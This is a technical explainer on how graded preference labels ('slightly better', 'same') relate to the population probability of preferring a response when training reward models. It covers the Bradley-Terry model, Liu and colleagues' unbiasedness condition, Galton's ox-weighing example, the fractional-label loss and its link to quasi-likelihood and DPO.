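# The probability model of ordinal feedback: how graded preference labels relate to the share of people who prefer a response

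## Graded comparisons and the probability they are meant to reveal

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would find that response. Developers of AI assistants need this estimate because much of what people want from an assistant can't be checked automatically. A computer can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it cannot check whether a story is engaging, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Developers therefore ask annotators, usually paid workers, to read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. They train the reward model on thousands of these choices, until it mostly scores the chosen response above the rejected one.

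The reward model's scores then replace the annotator's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the language model more likely to write responses that score well. Apple trained its 2025 models this way, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), using the reward model for general requests and rule-based answer checks for mathematics. Meta used its Llama 3 reward model to filter responses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the language model typically wrote 10 to 30 responses to a prompt, and the one the reward model scored highest became a training example.

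Many annotation forms let people say how strongly they prefer a response, with answers such as "better", "slightly better" and "same". These answers, called graded labels or ordinal feedback, have an order but no fixed distance between the steps. A choice alone gives only the direction of a preference, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResponseRank*. Knowing its strength also lets a developer infer comparisons that nobody made. For example, someone who strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B should prefer B to C. It is harder to infer from a graded label what people in general prefer, and doing so first requires a definition.

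### One choice as a random draw

For a prompt with two responses, the population preference probability, p, is the probability that a randomly drawn member of a population would pick the first response if made to choose between them. In the running example, p = 0.8, so 80% of the population would choose the first response.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which supplies the main probability model for graded labels, defines the population as everyone who uses the language and treats the annotator as a random draw from it. In practice, annotators are not recruited at random. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from NVIDIA, but the science questions went to people with relevant degrees and the programming questions to people with software experience. For MultiPref, a public set of about 10,000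 pairs, two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each pair, according to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). Strictly speaking, the labels are therefore evidence about the p of the annotator pool, and applying the result to everyone else requires a further argument.

Sometimes the population is a single person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies assistants that remember facts about their users. Its 87 participants judged responses to their own queries, and half of the responses were written using their personal memories, so no one else could judge in their place. The labels are still partly random because people change their minds. When ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later, they preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. A single label combines this inconsistency with the differences between people, and the two can't be separated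 from the label alone.

The words "made to choose" in the definition also matter because p depends on how people who see no difference are counted. Suppose that 70 of a hundred people prefer the first response, 10 prefer the second and 20 see no difference. If the 20 split evenly, which is the rule used throughout, p is 0.8. Leaving the 20 out makes p 70/80, or 0.875. The HelpSteer3 guidelines tell annotators who consider two responses tied to slightly prefer the shorter one, which would make p 0.9 if the first response is shorter and 0.7 if it is longer. Ties are common enough for the choice of rule to matter. In the memory study, 148 of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks were ties.

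A reward model gives out scores, so something has to connect scores to p. Write s for the reward difference, meaning the score of the first response minus the score of the second. The sigmoid function turns s into a probability:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The sigmoid function σ(s) equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the first response's score rises above the second's. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that p = σ(s). In the running example, where p = 0.8, the reward difference is therefore s = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Because p depends only on this difference, adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it, and a single reward has no meaning by itself.

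Zermelo devised this model for chess in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. They include an argument from a 1955 paper by Good that uses odds. Suppose people choose A over B at odds of 4 to 1, and B over C at odds of 2 to 1. The simplest consistent rule is to multiply the odds, so that people choose A over C at 8 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each response has one score, and the difference between two scores equals the log-odds. The model therefore cannot represent a population whose majorities run in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The choice of the sigmoid matters less, because replacing it with the cumulative normal curve gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data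 about equally well.

The usual training label is binary: 1 if the annotator picked the first response, 0 if the annotator picked the second. Liu and colleagues state the assumption that this label is a single random draw, equal to 1 with probability p. For the running pair, a randomly chosen annotator gives a 1 with probability 0.8, so the average label over many annotators approaches 0.8.

Training can recover p from these draws without anyone knowing it. The penalty, or loss, is −ln σ(s) when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − σ(s)) when the label is 0. Averaged over the population, the loss for the running pair is

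−0.8 ln σ(s) − 0.2 ln(1 − σ(s))

The loss is 0.69 at s = 0, 0.50 at s = 1.39 and 0.65 at s = 3, so setting s too high can give nearly as high a loss as setting it to zero. The slope of the loss curve is σ(s) − 0.8, which is zero where σ(s) = 0.8. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

In practice, each pair gets a handful of labels at most. Four annotators, as in MultiPref, would vote unanimously for the first response of the running pair 41% of the time and split three to one in its favour another 41%. Neither result is enough to show that p is 0.8, so the reward model has to pool evidence across many similar pairs. Graded answers might give a good estimate of p from fewer annotators, provided that we know how to interpret the grades.

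### The scales developers use

The forms differ in how many strengths of preference they offer and in whether an annotator may decline to choose. NVIDIA's earlier dataset, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), has the same options as HelpSteer3. The wording for MultiPref comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Data | Strengths on offer for the preferred response | Answer for no preference |
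|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | significantly better, better, slightly better, marginally better | none |
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | much better, better, slightly better | none, but annotators may mark both responses as invalid |
| MultiPref | significantly better, slightly better | tie |
| Memory study | much better, slightly better | about the same |

NVIDIA's form has six graded options and "neither response is valid". The researchers left out a tie option to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences. They code the six graded answers as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, with negative numbers favouring the first response. A seventh level, 0, appears only when they average several annotators' scores and round the result.

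The HelpSteer3 guidelines are unusually explicit about what each preference label means. Annotators also rate each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and "slightly better" is for pairs whose ratings differ by at most one point, where the difference is minor or a matter of personal taste. "Better" is for a gap of one or two points, and "much better" is for a gap of two or more. These instructions all concern how large a difference in quality the annotator sees, without reference to how many other people would agree.

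Even with such guidelines, annotators spread their answers differently from one batch of work to the next. In the general, science and programming parts of HelpSteer3, the averaged labels cluster around "better" in either direction, while in the multilingual part they cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest two causes. The contractor that ran the first three parts may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger judgments, while a different contractor, whose annotators hedged more often, ran the multilingual part. The multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may also have been easier. Neither explanation fits well alone, because the first contractor also ran HelpSteer2, where the labels cluster around zero, and the programming prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones. Whatever the cause, "slightly better" may not mean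 the same thing in two datasets.

Some labels come from language models instead of people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this practice to the high cost of human preference data. The language model is prompted to act as judge and gives a verdict, such as A, B or a tie. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave language models nearly the same guidelines as its human annotators, plus up to eight worked examples. A label from a language model is a draw from the population only to the extent that the model imitates people well.

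### Merging and discarding labels

Meta collected preference labels at four strengths for Llama 3 but used very little of that detail. It trained the reward model on pairs labeled "significantly better" or "better" and discarded pairs whose responses annotators found similar. It also dropped a term from Llama 2's loss that had required a wider gap in scores for stronger labels, because the term's benefit shrank as the data grew. Without that term, the two remaining labels have the same effect on the loss. Liu and colleagues open their paper with this case as an example of wasted information and paid work.

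If Meta had kept every pair but merged the labels, recording only the direction of each answer, the running pair would still yield a 1 with probability 0.8. The reward model could still learn p, though more slowly than it could with graded labels. Discarding pairs by strength can change the probability the model learns. Suppose 24 of the 80 people who favour the first response would use one of the top two labels, but only 2 of the 20 who favour the second would. The first response then wins 24 of the 26 remaining labels, and training moves the model towards 0.92 instead of 0.8. The target stays at 0.8 only if both groups use strong labels at the same rate, which here would mean 24 people and 6 people.

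NVIDIA's procedure has a similar effect. For each pair, its researchers keep the three annotations that agree most, average them, round to a whole number, and leave the pair out of training if the result is 0. Answers of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, so the pair is left out even though two of three people preferred the first response. This filter removed 22% of the samples in HelpSteer2. If three annotators judge the running pair and each answers "slightly better" for one side or the other, they disagree 48% of the time, and the pair is left out. When they agree, the label favours the first response in 0.512 of 0.520 cases, or 98.5%. A reward model that fits those labels learns a reward difference of about 4.16, three times the correct 1.39.

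The researchers' reason for this was that an average near zero signals low confidence and may add noise. The memory study offers some evidence for that view. Participants who had first answered "much better" preferred the same response three days later in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), against 17 of 29 (58.6%) for "slightly better". The researchers kept only the 291 "much better" pairs for their reward model. But the 15-point gap in agreement could easily be chance with groups this small, and 58.6% is still informative. If each answer were an independent draw with a fixed probability, that rate of agreement would correspond to a probability of about 0.71 for the favoured response, and 73.9% to about 0.85. Training a reward model to learn p requires the pairs with 0.71 as much as the others.

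Rules that discard similar pairs have probably thrown away more data as assistants have improved. Meta gathered more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of "negligibly better or unsure" answers rose steeply over time, because two good responses are hard to tell apart.

Practice has varied since then. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives Bradley-Terry as the most common objective, and its standard comparison record has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, but no field for strength of preference. HelpSteer3 (2025) kept the rule of dropping zeros. Apple's 2025 report refers to the loss used for the company's previous models. According to Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), that loss turned each strength into a probability. They object that Apple's probabilities,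 like Meta's margins, were picked by hand, without a model of how people arrive at their labels.

The strength of one person's preference and the share of people who hold it are separate quantities. If two responses are identical except for a typing error, nearly everyone will find the clean one slightly better, and p is close to 1. If one response refuses a delicate request and the other complies, people may feel strongly on both sides, so p could be 0.8 even though few people answer "slightly better". A probability model of ordinal feedback therefore has to specify what a developer can infer about p when one annotator answers "slightly better".

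## Giving each label a number so that the average equals the population probability

The average of many annotators' answers might be strong evidence of what everyone else would choose, even though one annotator's "slightly better" is weak evidence. The model of Liu and colleagues depends on this. The developer gives each graded label a label value between 0 and 1, and assumes that the values for any pair of responses average to the population probability p. On a three-label form, "worse" could be 0, "same" 0.5 and "better" 1. A five-label form could add 0.25 for "slightly worse" and 0.75 for "slightly better". Other numbers are possible, and in a summary for lay readers, Liu and colleagues give the example of turning "slightly better" into "60% of preference".

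### The unbiasedness condition

Take one pair of responses, draw an annotator at random, and let Z be the value of the label this annotator gives. The unbiasedness condition is

E[Z | pair] = p

The left side is the expected label value for that pair, which is the sum of each label's value times its probability. On the three-label form, the labels from the earlier hundred people (70 for the first response, 10 for the second and 20 undecided) average 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8, which equals p.

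The equation has to hold for each pair separately. It isn't enough for labels to be right on average across a dataset, with some pairs too high and others too low. Liu and colleagues call the condition "marginal unbiasedness" and also "wisdom of the crowd", and Liu and colleagues kept it when they published the paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025. (In the paper's text, "better" has the value 0 and "worse" the value 1. Reversing the direction changes nothing in the mathematics.)

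The condition does not involve reward scores, so it could hold even in a population where most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a pattern that no set of Bradley-Terry scores would fit. The developer uses scores only in training, when putting the label values into a loss function.

When the only labels are 0 and 1, the expected value of Z is the probability that Z = 1, so the condition becomes P(Z = 1) = p. This is the ordinary assumption about binary choices, that Z follows a Bernoulli distribution, like a single toss of a weighted coin.

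In a binary form, the average determines how often each label occurs. With three labels, one frequency can still be chosen freely, and with m labels, m − 2 can. That makes four for the HelpSteer forms and six for Llama 3's.

When the form has more than two labels, the condition needs evidence about how people use them. Random sampling guarantees only that the annotators' average label approaches the population's average label, which may not equal the share of people who would choose the first response. The binary condition is a special case that needs no such evidence, because it follows from the definition of p and doesn't require anyone to judge accurately.

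### What "same" has to mean

The three-label form shows what the extra assumption is. Suppose that everyone who answers "better" would pick the first response if they had to choose, and everyone who answers "worse" would pick the second. Let h be the share of the people answering "same" who would pick the first response. Then

p = P(better) + h × P(same)

E[Z] = P(better) + 0.5 × P(same)

The two lines are equal only if h = 0.5 or nobody answers "same". Using 0.5 therefore means assuming that people who say "same" would split evenly if they had to choose.

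The definition of p counts people with no preference as splitting evenly, so if "same" always means no preference, the condition is true by definition on this form. It can fail in practice if people who choose "same" lean slightly toward one response, or if a developer measures p with a form that has no "same" option and people with no preference guess unevenly.

Uneven guessing is a familiar problem in psychophysics, the study of how perception relates to physical stimuli. Observers typically compare two stimuli, for example by saying which of two lights is brighter. Fechner and most other early researchers let observers report that the two seemed equal. This practice faded when signal detection theory arrived, and many experimenters now tell undecided observers to guess. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) argue in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation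 Tasks* that observers guess with a bias towards the first or the second presentation, and that researchers can't separate this bias from what the observer perceived using binary answers alone. In their simulations, estimates were more accurate when observers could also answer that the stimuli seemed equal.

Suppose a bias of this kind affects the running pair, and 15 of the 20 undecided people guess whichever response appears first on the screen. The first response of the pair then gets 85 votes out of a hundred when it appears first and 75 when it appears second. If the form shows each order half the time, the average is 80. Random display order therefore keeps the split even on average when people guess by position, but it doesn't correct for a habit tied to content, such as the HelpSteer3 rule of favouring the shorter of two tied responses.

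### All the label patterns that satisfy the condition

Many patterns of answers have an average of 0.8. Theorem 3.2 in Liu and colleagues' paper describes all of them, starting from patterns with only two labels.

Choose a label value a below p and another, b, above it. There is exactly one way to mix the two so that the average is p:

P(Z = b) = (p − a)/(b − a)

P(Z = a) = (b − p)/(b − a)

The closer p is to b, the more often b has to occur. For the running pair with a = 0.5 and b = 1, the probability of "better" is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, and the probability of "same" is 0.4. If p equals a label's value, it is also possible that everyone gives that label.

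The other half of the theorem is that every distribution satisfying the condition is a mixture of these two-label patterns. To draw a label from a mixture, we choose one of the patterns at random, with fixed probabilities, and then draw a label from that pattern.

An example with five labels shows why this is true. Suppose 200 people judge the running pair. Of these, 100 answer "better" (1), 60 "slightly better" (0.75), 20 "same" (0.5) and 20 "slightly worse" (0.25). Their average is 0.8. Each "better" is 0.2 above the average and each "slightly better" is 0.05 below it, so one "better" balances four answers of "slightly better". In the same way, three answers of "better" balance two of "same", and eleven balance four of "slightly worse". The 200 people therefore divide into groups that use two labels each:

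| People in the group | "Better" | Other label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15 | 60 "slightly better" | 0.8 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 "same" | 0.8 |
| 75 | 55 | 20 "slightly worse" | 0.8 |

The groups use up all 100 answers of "better" because an average of 0.8 means that the total excess above 0.8 equals the total shortfall below it. The same procedure works for any finite list of labels. Each step pairs a label above p with one below it until one of the two runs out. This uses up at least one label and keeps the remaining excess and shortfall equal, so the process must end with nothing unmatched.

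The theorem also implies that a set of labels can express p only if p lies between the lowest and highest values in the set, because a two-label pattern needs one value on each side of p. Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as an example of values that a developer might assign to four strengths of preference. If 99% of people would choose the first response, the average is only 0.95 even when every annotator picks the strongest label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference should be ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.60, but an average of 0.95 corresponds to 2.94. Collecting more labels can't correct this error. A set that includes 0 and 1 avoids it because every probability lies within that range.

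### The spread that the condition leaves open

Individual labels can lie close to p or far from it and still average to p. The usual measure of this spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For a two-label pattern the variance is (p − a)(b − p), so it grows as either label moves away from p.

For the running pair, with the values 0, 0.5 and 1, different splits of answers can give the same average of 0.8. If q is the share of people who answer "same", then the shares for "better" and "worse" must be 0.8 − q/2 and 0.2 − q/2. Neither share can be negative, so q can range from 0 to 0.4. The variance of the label values is 0.16 − q/4, which falls as more people answer "same".

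| Pattern for p = 0.8 | "Worse" | "Same" | "Better" | Variance | Labels for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest values | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0.06 | 24 |
| Equal mixture of the other two patterns | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.11 | 44 |
| Extremes only | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.16 | 64 |

The standard error, the typical error of an average, is the square root of (variance ÷ number of labels). Under the nearest-values pattern, a developer needs 24 labels to estimate p to within about five percentage points, compared with 64 if everyone uses only the extremes, which is the same as giving binary labels. Graded answers can therefore reduce the number of annotators needed for a given precision, but only if people use the middle of the scale. The earlier hundred people produced the pattern in the middle row.

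Nearest-values labelling uses only the closest available values on either side of p. It gives the lowest variance of any pattern that satisfies the condition. By the theorem, every such pattern is a mixture of two-label patterns that all have average p, so its variance is the weighted average of theirs. That can't be lower than the smallest of their variances, which comes from the labels nearest to p.

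Adding more label options can reduce the variance further. With five equally spaced values, the two nearest to 0.8 are 0.75 and 1. Under nearest-values labelling, 80% of people answer "slightly better", 20% answer "better", and the variance falls to 0.01. Four answers would be enough for a standard error of 0.05. If the form had a label worth exactly 0.8, everyone would choose it, and one answer would be enough to determine p.

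As that last case shows, people can follow the rule only if they know p or behave as if they did. Liu and colleagues produce labels for their experiments by simulation: they take a known p, find the nearest label values and draw one of them with the probabilities in the theorem. Human annotators aren't given p. To follow the rule on the five-label form, they would all have to call the first response at least slightly better, even though a fifth of them would choose the second if they had to pick one.

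The unbiasedness condition doesn't require people to behave this way. When one response is a refusal, annotators may well split 80 to 20 between "better" and "worse", with nobody in the middle. The condition still holds, but the extra labels don't reduce the noise. The contrast is even greater for pairs with p = 0.5. Liu and colleagues argue that a "tied" option is useful because a person who sees a tie adds unnecessary noise when the form allows only "better" or "worse". If everyone sees a tie, adding that option reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0. If half the population strongly prefers each response, the variance stays at 0.25 because the noise comes from real disagreement.

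Because the condition leaves the spread of labels open, a developer who only wants p doesn't need to predict how many people will choose each label, and so makes fewer assumptions that could be wrong. But Afsharrad and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues' method, like Apple's, has no model of how people arrive at their labels. The objection is fair about the psychology but too strong about the mathematics, since Theorem 3.2 characterises every distribution that the condition allows. Graded labels alone can never show that the condition is false, because any pattern of answers to a pair satisfies it when p equals the average of those answers.

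### Galton's ox

Liu and colleagues support the condition with a famous example of accurate collective judgment. In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess the weight of an ox after slaughter and dressing, with prizes for the closest guesses. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards with the guesses, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787.

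In *Vox Populi*, an article in *Nature*, Galton (1907) reported the median, which is the middle guess when the guesses are put in order. It was 1,207 pounds, 9 pounds (0.8%) more than the ox's true weight of 1,198. The article didn't give the mean, which is the sum of the guesses divided by their number. A reader named Hooker estimated the mean from Galton's table at about 1,196 pounds and pointed out that it was closer to the true weight than the median. Galton (1907) gave the exact mean as 1,197 pounds in a reply three weeks after the article.

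Some of these numbers are wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's working papers and found that the median was 1,208 and that the organiser's letter gave the weight as 1,197. Galton had miscopied the weight as 1,198 in a draft, then apparently tried to correct it but changed the last digit of the median instead.

| | Published in 1907 | Corrected by Wallis |
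|---|---|---|
| Weight of the ox | 1,198 lb | 1,197 lb |
| Median guess | 1,207 lb | 1,208 lb |
| Mean guess | 1,197 lb | 1,197 lb |
| Error of the median | 9 lb | 11 lb |
| Error of the mean | 1 lb | 0 lb |

The mean, 1,197, was exactly right. Liu and colleagues correctly cite it as the average, and their condition also requires the mean. Galton preferred the median, which he argued was the democratic choice because a majority of voters would consider any other number too high or too low. The blog post *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* notes that Galton reported the mean only when someone asked and never defended it, and that people who know the story from James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* are repeating his version.

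The choice between the mean and the median matters for preference labels. In all three patterns for the running pair, more than half the people answer "better", so the median label is 1. This shows which response the majority prefers, but recovering the population probability of 0.8 requires the mean.

An error of zero also makes the crowd look more precise than it was. Karl Pearson later calculated that the guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so the standard error of the mean of 787 guesses is about 2.2 pounds. Another crowd of the same size and skill would probably have missed by a pound or two. The result is good evidence that these competitors had little shared bias about this ox, though it comes from a single case.

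The competitors may also have been unusually well qualified. A correspondent named Perry-Coste, whose letter appeared beside Galton's reply, suspected that most were butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle. Many probably entered such contests often, compared notes and corrected their later guesses. Galton answered that there were too many competitors for most to be experts, and that some guesses were wildly wrong, but he admitted he had no facts to settle the matter.

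### Whether the argument carries over to preference labels

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. If all 787 competitors had forgotten to subtract the weight of the hide, their mean guess would have been too high no matter how many cards Galton collected. The ox story supports the unbiasedness condition only to the extent that annotators are also free of shared errors, which is doubtful for several reasons.

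Galton's competitors estimated, in pounds, the same quantity that he compared with their average. Annotators usually aren't estimating p. Those following the HelpSteer3 guidelines, for example, judge how large the difference in quality is. The developer then converts their answers into numbers, and the choice of numbers affects the average. The 200 people in the five-label example average 0.8 if "slightly better" counts as 0.75 and "slightly worse" as 0.25, but 0.77 if the developer uses 0.6 and 0.4. The share of people who prefer the first response is the same in both cases, so at most one of these averages can equal it.

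Both averages may be wrong. If each of those 200 people would choose the response they rated higher, and the 20 who answered "same" would split evenly, then 170 people, or 85%, would choose the first response. The averages are lower because they count each "slightly better" as less than a full vote. This makes sense if annotators use that label when they are unsure what others would choose, or what they themselves would choose on another day. If they use it for a small but definite preference, the discount is a mistake shared by all the annotators.

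An annotator who calls a response "slightly better" never finds out what share of the population agrees. Annotators therefore can't learn from their errors the way people guessing an ox's weight at a cattle show could once it was weighed. Guidelines and training can make annotators more consistent with one another without making their average correct. For example, a contractor that trains its staff to give stronger judgments moves all their labels in the same direction.

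Another difference is that Galton had 787 guesses about a single animal, while most response pairs get one label or a handful. Liu and colleagues' model doesn't require several labels for each pair. Its condition concerns the average that a pair would have if many people labelled it, and training pools similar pairs. But a developer with one label for a pair can't tell whether that average would equal p. If the label is 0.75 and p is 0.8, the difference could be due to systematic bias or to chance in which annotator was drawn.

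To check a single pair, the developer needs an independent measurement of p. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes the obvious method, which is to collect M binary choices for the pair and average them. This requires many people. Suppose 400 people choose between the two responses in the running example and another 400 give graded labels with a variance of 0.11. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then about 0.026, so even with 800 people, a bias of five percentage points would only just stand out from chance.

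Checking the average over a whole dataset is easy but nearly worthless. Suppose half the pairs have p = 0.9 and an average label of 0.8, while the other half have p = 0.5 and an average label of 0.6. The overall averages are both 0.7, yet the average label for every pair is off by 0.1. If a coin toss decides which response counts as the first, and the values of opposite labels add up to 1, the check can't fail, because both averages will be close to 0.5 whatever the labels mean.

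For a more useful test between these extremes, the developer could sort the pairs by a feature that doesn't depend on the labels, such as whether the first response is longer or whether the second contains a typo. One group of people would give graded labels and another would make binary choices, with only one or two answers of each kind per pair. With a few hundred pairs in a category, a gap between the average label and the share choosing the first response would show that the condition fails for that category. The test would still miss errors that cancel within a category, so passing it would not prove that the condition holds for every pair.

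## Training a reward model on fractional labels

Because most pairs get only one or two labels, the averaging that the unbiasedness condition relies on has to happen during training, across many similar pairs. Liu and colleagues use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for this, and let the label take values between 0 and 1. For a reward difference s and a label value Z, the fractional-label loss is

L(s, Z) = −Z ln σ(s) − (1 − Z) ln(1 − σ(s))

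When the label Z is 1 or 0, one of the two terms in the loss is zero, which leaves the binary loss. A label of 0.75 gives a weight of 0.75 to the term that favors the first response and 0.25 to the term that favors the second.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained a reward model on three label values. People compared short clips of an agent's behaviour. If they called two clips equally good, the loss gave each clip equal weight, which amounts to Z = 0.5. If they couldn't compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out.

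Other ways of using preference strength give the model a different target. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a loss from NVIDIA's work on HelpSteer2 that keeps the binary label but multiplies each answer's loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the strength of the preference. Suppose the 80 people who favour the first response of the running pair call it "better" (weight 2), and the other 20 call the second response "slightly better" (weight 1). The first response then has 160 of the 180 weighted votes, so training moves the model towards a probability of 0.89. The fractional-label loss gives every answer the same total weight and divides a weak answer's weight between the two responses.

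### How each label moves the reward difference

Training changes s in whichever direction lowers the loss, so the effect of a label depends on the slope of the loss curve. The derivative of ln σ(s) is 1 − σ(s), and the derivative of ln(1 − σ(s)) is −σ(s). Therefore

dL/ds = −Z(1 − σ(s)) + (1 − Z)σ(s) = σ(s) − Z

The slope is the predicted probability minus the label. Training raises s when the slope is negative and lowers s when it is positive.

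| Label | Z | Slope when the model predicts 0.5 | Slope when the model predicts 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 1 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| Same | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Slightly worse | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Worse | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Once the model predicts 0.8, an answer of "slightly better" lowers the first response's lead, because its value, 0.75, is below the prediction. For the hundred people who answered on the three-label form, the upward and downward effects balance at a prediction of 0.8. The 70 answers of "better" raise s by 0.2 each, a total of 14. The 20 answers of "same" lower it by 0.3 each and the 10 answers of "worse" by 0.8 each, also a total of 14.

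Fractional labels also limit how far a single answer can move the model. If a pair's only label is 1, the loss keeps falling as s grows, so a model that memorises its training data will push s up without limit. If the label is 0.75, the loss is lowest at s = ln 3 (about 1.10) and rises beyond that point.

### The expected loss depends only on the average label

For a fixed s, the loss is a straight-line function of Z. Its expected value is therefore the loss at the average label:

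E[L(s, Z)] = −E[Z] ln σ(s) − (1 − E[Z]) ln(1 − σ(s)) = L(s, E[Z])

Liu and colleagues call this property "feedback affinity". The slope of the expected loss is σ(s) − E[Z], so the loss is lowest where σ(s) equals the average label. Under the unbiasedness condition, that average is p. All three labelling patterns for the running pair therefore produce the same expected loss curve, with its minimum at s = 1.39, even though their variances differ.

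The minimum loss is above zero. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) splits the loss into the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the entropy of the label. The KL divergence measures how far the predicted probability is from the label and is zero when they match, while the entropy doesn't depend on the model. For the running pair, the expected loss can't go below 0.50, the entropy of an 80/20 split, so a reward model with a loss of 0.50 on such pairs may already be as accurate as possible.

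If the condition fails, the model learns the average label instead of p. Of the 200 people whose five-level answers averaged 0.8, 85% would have chosen the first response. Training on their labels gives a reward difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, instead of the correct ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73.

The model also has to be flexible enough to produce the right s for every pair at once. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A. A reward model gives each response a single score. With equal numbers of labels for the three pairs, the loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. The model then predicts 0.5 for every pair, and its loss is 0.69 instead of the 0.50 it would get by predicting 0.8. Graded labels can't help, because only their averages affect the expected loss and those averages are still 0.8.

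### The same loss in older statistics

Statisticians were using this loss decades before anyone trained a reward model. An ordinary likelihood requires a formula for the probability of every possible observation. Wedderburn (1974), in *Quasi-likelihood functions, generalized linear models, and the Gauss-Newton method*, showed that a much weaker assumption is enough for estimation, namely a relation between the mean of the observations and their variance. *Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares* (1984) gives the general definition. For one observation Z with mean μ and a variance proportional to V(μ), the quasi-likelihood is any function whose slope in μ is

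(Z − μ) / V(μ)

The fractional-label loss follows from setting μ = σ(s) and V(μ) = μ(1 − μ), the variance of a binary label. The slope of σ(s) is also μ(1 − μ), so by the chain rule it cancels the denominator V(μ) and leaves Z − σ(s). This is the negative of the loss's slope, so minimising the loss is the same as maximising the quasi-likelihood. *Quasi-Likelihood Functions* (McCullagh, 1983) examined when quasi-likelihood estimates converge on the true parameters, using assumptions about means and variances instead of a full distribution.

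The closest precedent for training on fractional labels is *Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables* (Papke and Wooldridge, 1996), which studied the share of employees who join their firm's retirement plan. Fitting a straight line to the log-odds of each share would not work, because about 40% of the shares were exactly 1, and the log-odds of 1 are infinite. Labels of "better" and "worse" cause the same problem.

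Averaging the labels' log-odds also gives the wrong value. Suppose 87.5% of the labels for the pair in the running example are 0.9 and the rest are 0.1. The labels correctly average 0.8, but their log-odds average 1.65, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84.

Papke and Wooldridge instead put the fractions directly into the likelihood for binary outcomes, which gives the same formula as the fractional-label loss. They showed that the estimates converge to the right values if the formula for the mean is correct, whatever the distribution around that mean. For reward models, a correct mean requires both the unbiasedness condition and the Bradley-Terry model to hold. The method was awkward to use at the time because the standard software packages they knew either did not accept fractional outcomes or automatically converted them to binary ones, much as developers later merged graded labels.

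The usual standard errors assume the variance of a binary label. For the running pair under nearest-values labelling, this assumption would overstate the standard error by about 60%. Papke and Wooldridge recommend calculating standard errors from the observed residuals instead.

Their efficiency result may not carry over either. It says that no estimator in a broad class is more precise, provided the label's variance is a fixed multiple of p(1 − p). Under nearest-values labelling with three labels, the multiple varies from 0 at p = 0.5 to 0.375 at p = 0.8 and 0.44 at p = 0.9. The fractional-label loss still has the right target, but a loss that gave more weight to nearly tied pairs could in principle reach it with fewer labels.

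This history partly answers Afsharrad and colleagues' objection to losses without a model of human labelling. A loss can be justified by the mean label alone, and under some labelling processes this loss is an exact likelihood. But the statistical results are for models whose number of parameters stays fixed as the data grows. A reward model can have billions of parameters, enough to memorise its training set, so these results don't guarantee that the trained model will recover p.

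### Training a language model without a separate reward model

The same loss can train the language model directly. In RLHF, the reinforcement learning step raises the reward scores of the language model's responses without moving the model too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out which language model would be optimal for any given reward, then turned the formula round to express the reward in terms of the language model. One awkward term depends on the prompt alone, and it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. The reward difference becomes

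s = β [ln(π(first)/π₀(first)) − ln(π(second)/π₀(second))]

Here π is the probability that the language model gives to a response, π₀ is that probability before this training, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this s into the binary loss. Liu and colleagues put it into the fractional-label loss, which is still linear in Z, so the result about averages applies here too.

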